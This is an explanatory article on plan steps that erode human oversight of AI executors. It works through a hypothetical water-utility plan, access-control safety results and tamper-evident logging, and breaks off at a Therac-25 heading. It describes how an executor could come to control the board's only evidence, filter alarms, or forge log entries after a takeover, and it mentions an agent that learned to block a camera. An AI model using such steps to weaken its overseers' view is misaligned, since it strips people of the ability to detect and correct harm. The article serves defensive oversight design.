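# Plan steps that irreversibly weaken the oversight of later steps

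## How a plan is approved step by step, and what the approval relies on

An oversight-degrading step is a step in a plan that reduces people's ability to review later steps. The idea comes up in AI safety, where people might hand a large task over to AI systems in stages. One system writes a plan, people approve it piece by piece, and other systems carry out the approved pieces. Most steps act on the subject of the plan, such as a factory, a drug trial or a city's pipes. Some also affect people's means of monitoring the work and stopping it. If nobody can later undo such a change, people may go on approving every remaining step while knowing less and less about what they approve.

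Below, the planner is the system that proposes the plan. The executor is the system or group of systems that carries out approved steps. The reviewer is the person or body that approves, rejects, halts or reverses steps, possibly with help from AI.

### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes dividing planning and action among people and separate AI systems, whereas much of the older writing on AI risk pictured a single powerful agent that holds its own goals, makes its plans internally and acts on them. People prompt generative models, such as large language models, with a goal and get back a range of competing plans, most of which they discard. Separate systems criticise and compare the plans and help people choose among them. Executors then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, each under a limited brief with its own schedule and budget. Independent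 monitors track the results, and their findings guide revision of the plan.

In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that institutions already run ambitious projects this way, with planning teams, decision-makers, operating units and some form of monitoring, and that no one in them needs to understand everything.

The model describes roles but leaves open what fills them. Drexler allows that large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles, so the separation between an executor and its monitor is only as reliable as the arrangements that keep them apart. The safety argument does not need every component to be trustworthy. Drexler's March 2023 follow-up, *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, requires only that the systems usually do roughly what people want. He expects occasional serious mistakes, but they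 are tolerable because people enact the plan gradually and can revise it as they go, so little depends on any one proposal, evaluation or action.

In Drexler's model, people choose the plan, but he does not insist that a person approve every step. Readers who discussed the essay were unsure whether people would be responsible for each decision or whether an AI model of their preferences would take their place. Stepwise approval is a stricter rule that fits naturally with his model, under which each step runs only after a reviewer has judged it. When the executor finishes a step, it reports, and monitors check the report against their own readings. The reviewer compares the outcome with what the plan forecast, and then approves the next step, sends the plan back for revision, or orders the executor to stop or to undo what it has done.

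*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a technical version of the same rule. Software holds an action until a person with the authority to approve it decides. Meanwhile, the executor continues any work that does not depend on the held action. After the decision, the software re-evaluates the dependent actions against current telemetry (the readings that come back from the system) before any of them runs. Other work is allowed to continue because organisations would have an incentive to oversee less if every held action stopped everything.

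### A ten-step plan for a city's water

In a hypothetical example, a city asks an AI planner for a plan to modernise its water utility at lower cost. The planner writes ten steps, and a board of engineers and city officials reviews each one before it runs. An AI evaluator helps the board compare costs and risks. For simplicity, a single executor carries out all the steps.

At first the board has good sources of information. The city laboratory keeps its own logs from sensors that the executor does not control. Manual crews read gauges, take samples and can work the valves by hand. Laboratory results, crew notes and customers' complaints reach the board directly.

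| Step | What the executor does | Benefit | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maps the pipes, pumps and valves | Better repair schedule | None |
| 2 | Repairs the worst leaks | Less water lost | None |
| 3 | Runs one district's pumps on an automatic timetable | Lower power bill | None |
| 4 | Merges the independent sensor logs into its own dashboard | One system to maintain instead of two | None when taken |
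| 5 | Retires the manual crews | Lower wage bill | None when taken |
| 6 | Makes its weekly report the board's only source | Less staff time on paperwork | None when taken |
| 7 | Moves billing to new meters | Fewer billing errors | None |
| 8 | Sets the dose of disinfectant without a human operator | Lower chemical costs | Under-treated water could spread disease |
| 9 | Lowers the pressure across the network at night | Fewer leaks | Low pressure could draw dirty groundwater in through cracks |
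| 10 | Closes the older of two treatment works | Large saving on upkeep | No reserve if the other works fails |

Suppose the planner makes honest forecasts and explains every step clearly. Steps 4, 5 and 6 do save the money, and no household gets worse water on the day the board approves each of them. Drexler recommends that evaluators favour plans whose explanations stand up to scrutiny, and this plan would do well on that test.

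### What the board relies on when it says yes

When the board approves step 3, it is not also approving step 8. It probably hasn't studied step 8 closely, and it has little reason to, because it will review that step later with better information. This is why working in increments is attractive. Drexler (2019) makes the same point about strategy in general in *Reframing Superintelligence*: people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so adopting one need not commit them for the long term. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler goes further and holds that the problem of corrigibility, the difficulty of getting an AI system to accept correction, does not arise when plans include plans for their own revision.

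Both claims hold only if somebody can still tell that the plan needs revising and can still get it revised.

A little arithmetic shows how much an early approval leans on that condition. Let *q* be the chance, as the board sees it at step 3, that the plan contains a serious fault which will only come out in steps 8 to 10. Let *L* be the loss if the fault runs its course, and let *r* be the chance that a later review catches it in time. The expected loss that the board accepts by carrying on is then

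*q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

If *q* is 10%, *L* is $50 million and *r* is 90%, the expected loss is $0.5 million. If the finished plan is worth $2 million to the city, going ahead looks sensible. But if *r* is 30% and everything else stays the same, the expected loss is $3.5 million, and the board should stop. The figures are made up and the calculation is crude (it ignores what the reviews cost and what the city loses by abandoning a half-built project), but it shows how much the decision depends on *r*. The engineering of step 3 doesn't determine *r*. In practice the board estimates *r* by assuming that it will review step 8 about as well as it reviewed step 2.

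Later review is also expensive, so it is a natural place to look for savings. Drexler's 2019 report describes three roles for people in AI research and development. They can set the objectives, they can monitor the process and step in when something looks unsafe, or they can participate inside it, which may slow it down. He argues that basic AI research can go fast without people inside the loop, but expects many applications that act directly on the human world to need extensive human involvement. A water utility is plainly such an application, and stepwise approval puts people inside the loop ten times. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that effective oversight can be a significant expense for those who deploy AI agents and can reduce the autonomy that makes the agents useful.

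### Seeing, judging and changing

Oversight here means the reviewer's ability to see what the executor does, judge it correctly and change it. So far, "review" has covered all three abilities.

Published definitions divide oversight in much the same way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. It adds that intervening requires enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough control to do it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) names the capacities to monitor, interpret and intervene. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to monitor the system's operation, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and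 stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*).

For the water board, seeing means having readings from the pipes. Judging also requires something to compare them with, such as a second set of measurements from a source that the executor cannot edit, and people who know what a bad reading looks like. Changing means that the board's orders to stop take effect. If the board wants a valve shut and the executor's software does not shut it, a crew has to shut it by hand.

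Each of these abilities is of little use without the others. A board with excellent readings but no crews can only watch contamination spread, and without readings the crews do not know which street to go to. If the board has both but can no longer tell a sensor fault from a real change in the water, it will either ignore alarms or shut off the supply for no reason.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier work. They are causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two concern the overseer's own condition, since a person who is exhausted or does not care oversees badly even with perfect information and a working stop button. The division into seeing, judging and changing does not list these two separately,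 but they can be included under judging. For example, a step that sent the board four hundred approval requests a day would reduce its ability to judge them, even if every request contained accurate data.

This is also why the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in digital and physical settings, recommends that evaluators measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental load they carry and how the system recovers. An evaluator can learn almost none of this from the presence of an approval button. The paper also says that oversight requires meaningful alternatives. The water utility has one as long as it still employs the crews, because the board can reject the executor's way of running the pumps and have the crews run them instead.

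### What makes a step oversight-degrading

A step is oversight-degrading if it reduces the reviewer's ability to see, judge or change later steps, whatever its motive or other effects. Reducing one of these abilities is enough, even if the step improves another. Step 4 may well make the sensor data easier to see, since the board can open one screen instead of requesting files from the laboratory. But it still counts as oversight-degrading, because once the separate logs are gone the board has nothing to check that screen against and is less able to judge what it sees.

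Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where the AI system does its work, from an oversight layer, where people watch and intervene. Information flows up from the task layer and interventions flow down to it. They describe the arrangement of these parts as static, with only the flows moving. An oversight-degrading step doesn't fit this description, because it is an action in the task layer that changes the oversight layer. Retiring the crews is a line in the utility's operating budget, but it also removes one of the board's ways to intervene.

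The definition is broad enough to include many ordinary cost-saving measures. If the utility saves fuel by inspecting its reservoirs every month instead of every week, it reduces somebody's ability to see what is happening there. The board may reasonably accept that. Calling a step oversight-degrading identifies a loss the board should consider, but the decision also depends on how large the loss is and whether the city can reverse it.

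The definition leaves out motive partly because the planner may not have one in any useful sense. Drexler's planners are generative models that answer a prompt, and a prompt to save money is enough to produce step 5. A planner that wanted the crews out of the way could write the same step with the same savings. The board would see the same text, and the loss of oversight would be the same. There is also evidence that oversight can decay without anyone intending it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, argues that current ways of building and deploying AI agents wear down the people who oversee them, and that continued use of automated systems erodes the skills that reliable oversight needs.

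Weakening oversight is separate from causing harm. Step 9 could make people ill, and an engineer can work out how by studying the pressure, the state of the pipes and the soil around them. The same kind of study would find nothing wrong with step 5, because the crews' departure does nothing to the water. The damage appears only when the board later wants to check or countermand something, so reviewers who check each step only for harm will approve it. A single step can do both kinds of damage, as dismissing the crews in the middle of a flood would.

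An oversight-degrading step also differs from a breach of the rules. If the executor cut the laboratory's connection to the sensors one night without permission, the board would see about as little as it would after step 4. But access controls, alarms and audits exist to catch unauthorized actions, and anyone who discovered the cut connection would know at once that something was wrong. Step 4 leaves no violation to discover, because the planner proposed it openly, the evaluator costed it, and the board voted for it.

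The more careful approval software described in *AI Agents Under EU Law* might also miss the connection between steps 5 and 8. That software traces which actions need data from which other actions. Setting the disinfectant dose in step 8 needs no data from the retirement of the crews in step 5, so the two steps appear independent and the software would not hold one because of the other. The board's review of step 8 does depend on the crews, but the software doesn't track the board's reviews. The software can still compare step 8 with current telemetry when that step comes up, but by then the telemetry comes from the executor's dashboard.

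## Why every step can pass its check while the later checks fail

A water board with its own sensor logs and its own crews might well refuse step 8, which lets software set the dose of disinfectant without a human operator. After steps 4, 5 and 6, the same board could apply the same test to the same step and approve it. Nobody has to break a rule or tell a lie for this to happen. The argument needs four premises:

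1. The board approves a step when it finds no unacceptable harm in what that step does.
2. Some later steps are harmful, and the public relies on the board's later reviews to stop them.
3. An earlier step can weaken those reviews without harming anyone itself.
4. The board's test for the earlier step does not count weaker reviews as a harm.

The board can therefore approve the earlier step correctly, by its own test, and then approve the harmful later steps by mistake. It would still refuse step 8 if it knew what the step would do to the water, but it can no longer find out. The conclusion is only that this can happen. How likely it is depends on how much the earlier step weakens review and on whether premise 4 is true of the board.

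Stepwise approval tests for properties that a step can have on its own, such as not fouling the water. But "the board always has a reading that the executor cannot edit" is a property of the whole sequence of steps. If the city starts with two such readings, a step that removes either one leaves the property intact, but two steps that each remove a different one break it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, report from their work on coding agents that a guarantee enforced decision by decision can fail over a whole run.

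### Why checking line by line works for a proof

People also check mathematical proofs one step at a time, and there the method works. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true statements to a false one, every line is true, however long the proof is. Accepting line 4 gives the reader one more statement to use at line 5, but it doesn't change the rules for judging line 5 or make the reader worse at applying them.

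Reviewing a plan on paper is much like checking a long proof. The board could read all ten steps in an afternoon and be as capable at the end as at the beginning. But when the executor carries out steps between reviews, carrying out step 4 changes what the board can look at when it reviews step 5. Checking a proof line by line relies on the checker staying sound from one line to the next, and a plan doesn't guarantee that. The board could avoid the problem by judging all ten steps in advance, but then it couldn't use what it hoped to learn along the way, which was the reason for working in increments.

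Milawa, a program for finding and checking proofs, is unusual in letting a step replace the checker. It starts from a Lisp program of about 2,000 lines, according to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, and repeatedly replaces it with checkers that can accept larger leaps of reasoning. Kookamara's *Milawa* explains why this is safe. Before checker B replaces checker A, A must verify a proof that B accepts only formulas that A would accept. B then does the same for C, and so on.

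So a plan can change its own checker safely, at least in principle. Step 4 also replaces the board's way of checking, but the board approves the replacement because one system costs less to maintain than two. The board has no proof that the dashboard will expose every fault the separate logs would have exposed, and it probably could not get such proof for a city's pipes.

### How much depends on the check at step 4

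Suppose steps 8, 9 and 10 all contain faults that the board ought to refuse. The board catches each fault with probability 0.9, and catching or missing one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all three escape is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now let step 4 cut the catch rate to 0.3. The chance becomes

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or 343 times as high. These are the right numbers if catching any one fault would make the board stop and re-examine the whole plan. If each fault does its own damage regardless, what matters is the chance that at least one escapes, which goes from 27% to 97%.

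The board also reviews step 4 itself. If it refuses that step with probability *s*, the chance that all three later faults escape is

*s* × 0.001 + (1 − *s*) × 0.343.

| Chance that the board refuses step 4 | Chance that all three later faults escape |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 0.44% |
| 99.7% | 0.20% |
| 100% | 0.10% |

A 90% catch rate is enough at steps 8 to 10, where three reviews can each catch what the others miss. At step 4, the same rate leaves a total risk 35 times the minimum. To keep the total near 0.002, twice the minimum, the board has to get step 4 right about 99.7% of the time. A board that looks only for direct harm has almost no reason to refuse step 4, so it is close to the top row.

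The requirement tightens as the number of later faults grows. With *k* later faults and the same drop in the catch rate, the risk doubles once the board lets step 4 through more often than one time in 7<sup>*k*</sup> − 1. That is one time in 6 for one later fault, one in 48 for two and one in 342 for three. The figures are invented, like those for *r* earlier, but the pattern does not depend on them. The more a plan relies on several later reviews to back each other up, the less it can tolerate a mistake about a step that weakens all of them.

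These calculations assume that the board's mistakes are independent. Often they won't be, because the same people review every step with the same AI evaluator. Suppose that in 5% of cases a shared blind spot, such as a flaw in the evaluator, makes the board miss all three faults, while its average catch rate stays at 90%. In the other 95% of cases it then misses each fault about 5.3% of the time. The chance that all three escape is just over 5%, fifty times the figure for independent errors, and even a perfect check on step 4 cannot lower it. At the extreme, where the board either catches everything or misses everything, the chance is 10% before step 4 and 70% after it.

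Correlation therefore makes the later reviews less useful even before step 4. It also makes the effect of step 4 look smaller, since the risk rises by a factor of 7 instead of 343.

But an oversight-degrading step can also cause the correlation. At the start, the board has laboratory logs, crew notes and customers' complaints, and a fault missing from one may show up in another. After steps 4 to 6, a single error in the executor's dashboard and reports could hide the faults in steps 8, 9 and 10 together. Even if the dashboard is good and the board still catches 90% of faults at each step, the chance that all three escape could rise from 0.001 to as much as 0.1. If the board tested itself on one step at a time, it would find the same 90% as before and conclude that nothing had changed.

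### Steps that do their damage together

So far a single step has done the weakening. The planner could also reach much the same result in smaller moves.

Suppose the executor installs its own chlorine monitor at the treatment works, next to the city laboratory's. The board now has two readings instead of one, which improves oversight. For a year the monitors agree. The planner then proposes to retire the laboratory's monitor as redundant, since calibrating it costs money. The board compares a year of figures, finds no significant difference and approves. Some months later the executor updates its own monitor to report hourly averages, which reduces false alarms. After that, a ten-minute drop in chlorine barely changes the figure the board sees.

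Each approval was reasonable given the evidence the board had. The year of agreement was good evidence that the executor's monitor was accurate during that year, when a second monitor could reveal its errors, but much weaker evidence of what would happen after the second monitor was gone. The order of the steps also mattered. If the executor had switched to hourly averages while both monitors were running, their readings would have differed at the first brief drop, and someone would have asked why.

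Retiring the laboratory's monitor is the oversight-degrading step by the definition used here, because the board then loses a reading that the executor cannot edit. But the earlier installation made the retirement look harmless, and only the later update hid anything. An engineer who reviewed only the update would see a sensible change to a noisy instrument, and it would have been no more than that if the laboratory's monitor had still been in place.

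*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces this pattern to two capabilities and a forbidden result. A system that combines both capabilities can reach the result, but a system with only one cannot. The water example combines the executor's ability to alter its own monitor with the absence of any other monitor, so the executor can alter the board's only reading. Spera, whose method is the subject of a provisional patent, concedes that the mathematical observation is not new.

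Reviewers can use the proof that a diagram whose arrows each run from one capability to another cannot represent such a case unless someone adds artificial points to stand for the combinations. A board that maps its plan by asking which step leads to which harm would miss the case too, because neither ingredient leads to the harm by itself. Joint requirements, where a task needs several things at once, also seem to be common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools. Most of these are presumably innocent, so the figure is weak evidence of how often dangerous combinations occur.

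Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, raises a similar worry about permissions. Each permission in a chain may look harmless, but together they may create a risk that a reviewer checking them one at a time would miss. For instance, an AI agent may have no access to sensitive data but still have the authority to approve someone else's access.

### Can permitted commands ever leak a right?

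Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) gave this problem a precise form in *Protection in Operating Systems*, which models a computer's protections as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. Commands change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. Many commands first check whether certain rights are present and do nothing if they are not.

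An example system has three commands. The first two come from their paper, and the third adapts a command for delegating read access in Amthor's *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017).

- *Create*: anyone may make a new file and become its owner.
- *Confer write*: the owner of a file may give anyone the right to write to it.
- *Delegate write*: anyone who can write to a file may give someone else the same right.

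The city laboratory creates a file for its sensor log. It gives the maintenance office write access so the office can record when it replaces a sensor. The office finds keeping these records tedious and delegates its write access to the executor, which already schedules the replacements.

| After the command | Laboratory | Maintenance office | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Create* | Owns the log | No right | No right |
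| *Confer write* | Owns the log | Can write | No right |
| *Delegate write* | Owns the log | Can write | Can write |

*Create* has no condition to test. The software tested a condition for each of the other two commands, and both conditions held. The executor can now edit the record that the board uses to judge it, although the laboratory, which owns the record, never agreed to this.

In the model, a command leaks a right when it enters the right in a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison and colleagues stress that leaks are not necessarily bad, since any useful system has to hand out rights. They therefore suggest removing the trusted parties from the table before asking whether a right can spread. Here the laboratory would remove itself from the table and ask whether the maintenance office could pass the right on. The safety question is whether any sequence of permitted commands,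 starting from a given table, ever leaks the right. This question concerns a property of the whole run, so testing the conditions of one command at a time does not answer it.

They proved that no algorithm can answer it for every protection system and every starting table. In the proof, a protection system imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol in that cell and, if the machine is currently reading the cell, the machine's internal state. Ownership links each cell to the next, and each command carries out one move. The system leaks a chosen right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

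An algorithm can answer the question when every command makes only one change to the table. If a leak is possible, it can happen within a limited number of commands, so a computer can try all the sequences up to that length. Harrison and colleagues considered this class much too restricted to describe interesting systems. Even *create* falls outside the class, because it both adds the file and records the owner. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) repaired a mistake in the proof supporting this method, which had wrongly ignored commands that delete things.

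The general result does not stop anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, as the 1976 paper itself points out. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that same year in which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) gave an efficient algorithm for deciding safety in a well-known scheme where owners hand out rights. They called it a myth that safety is undecidable for such schemes in general.

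Even when the safety question is decidable, it can be hard to answer. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, safety is coNP-complete in NGAC, a modern standard for access control. Roughly, anyone who has found a leaking sequence can demonstrate it quickly, but nobody knows a quick general way to show that none exists. An overseer would want rules that keep incompatible roles apart, such as a rule against letting one person both prepare and authorise paychecks, but such rules brought the paper's algorithm close to its worst case.

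A fixed ten-step plan is simple by comparison. The board can trace the one sequence on paper and see who ends up with which rights. The difficulty returns when the planner revises the plan as work proceeds, as Drexler's model intends, because the board then has to consider every sequence that future revisions might produce. (Whether undecidability carries over to AI agents is a separate question.)

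### A rule that no step may shrink what is protected

The board can restrict which steps may run instead of searching through possible futures. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true.

Let *P*<sub>*t*</sub> be the set of things that exist after step *t* and that the board's oversight depends on. The starting set, *P*<sub>0</sub>, might include a chlorine reading that the executor cannot edit, a crew that can close any valve by hand, and the board's power to halt the work. The board's one rule is that step *t* may run only if everything in *P*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is also in *P*<sub>*t*</sub>, so a step may add to the set but not remove anything from it.

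Everything in *P*<sub>0</sub> therefore survives the whole run. The claim is trivially true at the start. Suppose *P*<sub>*t*−1</sub> contains all of *P*<sub>0</sub>. Under the rule, step *t* can run only if *P*<sub>*t*</sub> contains all of *P*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, so *P*<sub>*t*</sub> also contains all of *P*<sub>0</sub>. By induction, the claim is true after every step, regardless of their number or order.

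The board can apply this rule at step 4 without foreseeing step 8, because it compares the list before the step with the list after it. The rule turns a property of the whole run into one that each step can satisfy alone, as stepwise approval requires.

This kind of induction can still go badly wrong if the steps can change the terms the board uses to state its condition. The standard example comes from military computing. In Bell and LaPadula's security model, users have clearances, files have classifications, and a state counts as secure only if nobody can read a file classified above their clearance (the full definition has further conditions). If the system starts secure and every action leads to a secure state, it stays secure. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, responded with an imaginary System Z. Whenever a user requests any file, System Z lowers every user and every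 file to the lowest level and grants the request. Each resulting state passes the test because no file is classified above anyone's clearance, even though everyone can now access every file.

The logic is valid, but McLean points out in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the theorem can be proven even for obviously insecure models. He proposes placing conditions on actions as well as on states. The water board faces the same danger if its condition is that it sees every reading on the list of important readings, but steps are allowed to shorten that list. The list and the rule that protects it must therefore be protected too.

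The protection a check gives can also depend on the baseline it uses. Tripunitara and Li noticed that the 1976 paper describes a right appearing where it did not exist "before", which could mean just before the latest command or at the start of the run. The strict rule above gives the same protection on either reading. But suppose the board relaxes the rule to allow any step that lowers its catch rate by no more than 5% of the rate just before that step. Ten such steps can lower the rate from 0.9 to 0.54, even though each stays within the allowance. If the board instead compares each step with the starting rate, and the first step uses the full allowance, it will refuse the second.

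The strict rule forbids steps 4, 5 and 6 as the planner wrote them. Read literally, it also stops the laboratory from replacing an old gauge with a better one, because the old gauge would leave the set, and the city from ever retiring equipment that really is redundant. McLean discusses a comparable ban on changing the security levels of files in use and judges that a model without exceptions would be "too confining to be practical".

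The board can loosen the rule by protecting functions instead of particular pieces of equipment. The laboratory may then replace its gauge if it can show that the new one does everything the old one did, which is close to what Milawa requires of a new checker. But the rule then depends much more on its wording. If the list mentions only "a chlorine reading", the board can retire the laboratory's monitor and keep the executor's without breaking the rule. Listing "a chlorine reading that the executor cannot edit" would prevent this. The induction protects only what somebody thought to write down, and only if the board applies the comparison correctly each time.

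### Whether a careful reviewer would simply ask

An obvious objection to Premise 4 is that a careful board would ask whether each step will leave it able to review the remaining steps as well as it can now. This would be non-myopic approval, in which the board judges a step partly by its expected effect on the future. Developers could also use such judgements to train a planner. If the board asks this question and gets a correct answer, the argument fails. How often it can get a correct answer depends on the kind of effect the step has.

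Some effects are visible in the description of the step. Step 5 retires the manual crews, and a reviewer can find the problem by asking who will then close a valve by hand. People ask similar questions in other fields. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes*, drawn from a 2003 law review article, points out that a decision about voter eligibility or supermajority requirements may lead to further changes, because it alters who makes later decisions or how many votes those decisions need. The 99.7% target also looks easier to meet for visible effects, since two reviewers who each independently catch 95% of such steps would together catch 99.75%. I find the objection largely convincing for these effects, provided that the approval form includes the question.

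Other effects appear only when steps are combined. When the executor installs its chlorine monitor, the true answer to the board's question is that review will improve. The executor later switches to hourly averages, and the true answer then is that the board will lose a little detail. But by that point the board has retired the laboratory's instrument, and the only one left belongs to the executor, so the loss matters more than it would on its own. To notice this, the board needs a running record of what it could check at the start, what it can still check, and who controls each source, and it has to judge every new step against that record.

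Opaque effects are harder still. Suppose the executor proposes new software for deciding which sensor alarms to show the board. The planner and the AI evaluator may not know whether the software will hide a real contamination alarm, because that depends on how it behaves in conditions that nobody has seen yet. The board can test it on old alarms, but Amthor describes a limit on searches of access-control systems that also applies here: a search can prove that a system leaks, but finding no leak doesn't prove that it is safe. The hardest leaks to find appear only after long chains of commands, each of which depends on the one before. The board would probably do better to keep the unfiltered alarms somewhere the executor cannot reach, so that it doesn't have to predict what the software will do.

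Timing also limits how useful the question is. At step 4 the board can check the planner's answer against the laboratory's logs and the crews' experience. After step 6 it can still ask how step 8 will affect its later reviews, but the figures in the answer will come from the executor's weekly report.

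## Steps that alter monitoring, records and independent safeguards

When the board considers step 4, somebody will ask whether the executor's dashboard is better than the laboratory's separate sensor logs. In several ways it probably is. But a monitoring channel, meaning everything between an event in the pipes and the board's learning of it, can get better in one respect and worse in another. Five properties matter to a reviewer:

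- *Coverage*: which places, quantities and times the channel observes.
- *Fidelity*: how closely the figure on the screen matches what happened.
- *Delay*: how long the figure takes to reach the board.
- *Retention*: how long the record lasts, and in how much detail.
- *Independence*: whether the channel still gives the right answer when the executor is wrong, and whether the executor can alter it.

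In one experiment, an AI agent learned to block a camera, which obviously removes coverage. Step 4 can lower all five properties through ordinary improvements.

### What the board loses when the logs merge

While merging the logs, the executor drops twenty pressure sensors because their readings nearly always match those of a neighbouring sensor. The board loses almost no information on a normal day, but some of the dropped sensors are on hilltops and at the far ends of the network, where readings differ from the neighbour's mainly when pressure is low. When step 9 lowers the pressure at night, the board needs to know whether it fell too far anywhere, but it can only check the places that still have sensors.

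Cleaning up data can reduce its fidelity. EPA's *Online Water Quality Monitoring Primer* (2015) describes displays that range from a screen of recent values at one location to a map with the status of every station, and alerts that range from simple thresholds to complex algorithms. Suppose the new dashboard also has a filter that reduces false alarms by replacing readings that look impossible with the last good value. Some time after step 8, the disinfectant pump stops for twenty minutes and chlorine drops from 0.8 milligrams per litre to almost nothing. The filter treats the low readings as sensor errors and replaces them with 0.8, so the board cannot later tell from the record that dosing stopped.

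Suppose water takes six hours to travel from the treatment works to the first homes, and closing the valves takes two. The board then has four hours to learn of a bad dose. The laboratory's logs update every 15 minutes, which is fast enough. The dashboard runs a quality check overnight before it publishes anything, so its figures are more accurate but can be a day old. At step 8 the board could no longer count on stopping badly treated water before people drink it.

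Organisations tend to shorten how long they keep detailed records to save storage. Suppose the dashboard keeps readings for 90 days and then replaces them with daily averages. The board can still chart the past five years, but at step 10 it has to decide whether the city can manage without the older treatment works, and it wants to know how often demand needed both works at once. Daily averages don't show a two-hour peak on a hot afternoon, and buying more storage later won't recover the original readings.

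Step 4 reduces independence by design, because the same software now runs the pumps and supplies the evidence about them. If the software mistakes a closed valve for an open one, it may give the wrong command and then record that the command worked. The board has no second channel to check the dashboard against, so it is also less likely to notice the other four losses.

Published descriptions of AI agents cover record-keeping much more often than independent checks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers, about systems that act on a user's behalf. Monitoring or traces of what the agent did were clearly present in 37. Only six clearly included a check before a consequential action, and only four clearly showed that the checker was independent of the system that did the work. A second call to the same model did not automatically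 count as independent. One person did most of the coding, the sample was not meant to be representative, and developers may have controls that they don't describe, so the counts are evidence about documentation. A buyer relying on that documentation could confirm that an agent keeps a log much more easily than that anything else checks it.

### Why a tamper-evident log protects only the past

The board might try to make up for lost independence with cryptography. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to secure logs on a machine that somebody might take over. The method takes little computation and relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the log's first secret key.

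Leaving out the encryption that keeps entries private, the logging machine does four things for each entry:

1. It combines the entry with a fingerprint of all the earlier entries to make a new fingerprint.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag for that fingerprint.
3. It puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key.
4. It erases the old key.

If *K*<sub>*j*</sub> is the key for entry *j*, *F*<sub>*j*</sub> the fingerprint and *H* a one-way function, then

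*F*<sub>*j*</sub> = *H*(*F*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, entry *j*), tag *j* = MAC(*K*<sub>*j*</sub>, *F*<sub>*j*</sub>), *K*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where MAC is a standard calculation whose result nobody can produce without the key.

Suppose the laboratory holds *K*<sub>1</sub>, and a machine at the treatment works logs the chlorine level every hour. After the second entry, the executor takes over the machine under step 4. Then the disinfectant pump fails, but the executor's software keeps logging the old value.

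| Entry | Real chlorine (mg/l) | Logged chlorine (mg/l) | Key | Does the tag pass? | Could the executor have forged the entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | *K*<sub>1</sub>, erased | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | *K*<sub>2</sub>, erased | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | *K*<sub>3</sub>, held by the executor | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | *K*<sub>4</sub>, held by the executor | Yes | Yes |

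To check the log, the laboratory starts from *K*<sub>1</sub>, computes the other three keys and recomputes every tag. All four match the tags in the log. The executor could not have changed entry 2 unnoticed, because a new tag would need *K*<sub>2</sub>, and nobody can compute *K*<sub>2</sub> from *K*<sub>3</sub>. The check would also reveal a deletion of entry 2, because the later fingerprints depend on it. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity.

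Entries 3 and 4 have valid tags but false contents. The executor can also keep a copy of *K*<sub>3</sub> instead of erasing it, and use it to rewrite both entries at any time until the laboratory collects the log. So after the takeover, the tags don't even prove what the executor first wrote.

Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker gains control. If the attacker takes over before the machine replaces its key, the entry it is writing is also exposed. Cryptography cannot prevent deletion and can only reveal it once the trusted machine sees the log. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a printer.

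Their method assumes that a takeover is an unusual event that the log's owner wants to detect, but in the water plan the board votes for it. An auditor who tests the log a year after step 4 will find that every tag passes, and may reasonably report that the log is intact, although the test doesn't check whether the past year's readings are true. The board can still use the older entries to compare this winter's chlorine with last winter's, which would expose a crude falsification but not one that continues the old pattern.

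Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several logging machines record fingerprints of one another's logs, so that a rewritten log will no longer match the fingerprints held by the other machines. Merging the logs into one makes this check impossible. Sending each entry to the laboratory immediately would prevent later rewriting, but the executor would still choose what to send. For step 8, the board needs a chlorine sensor that sends its readings to the laboratory without going through the executor's machine.

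### The Therac-25

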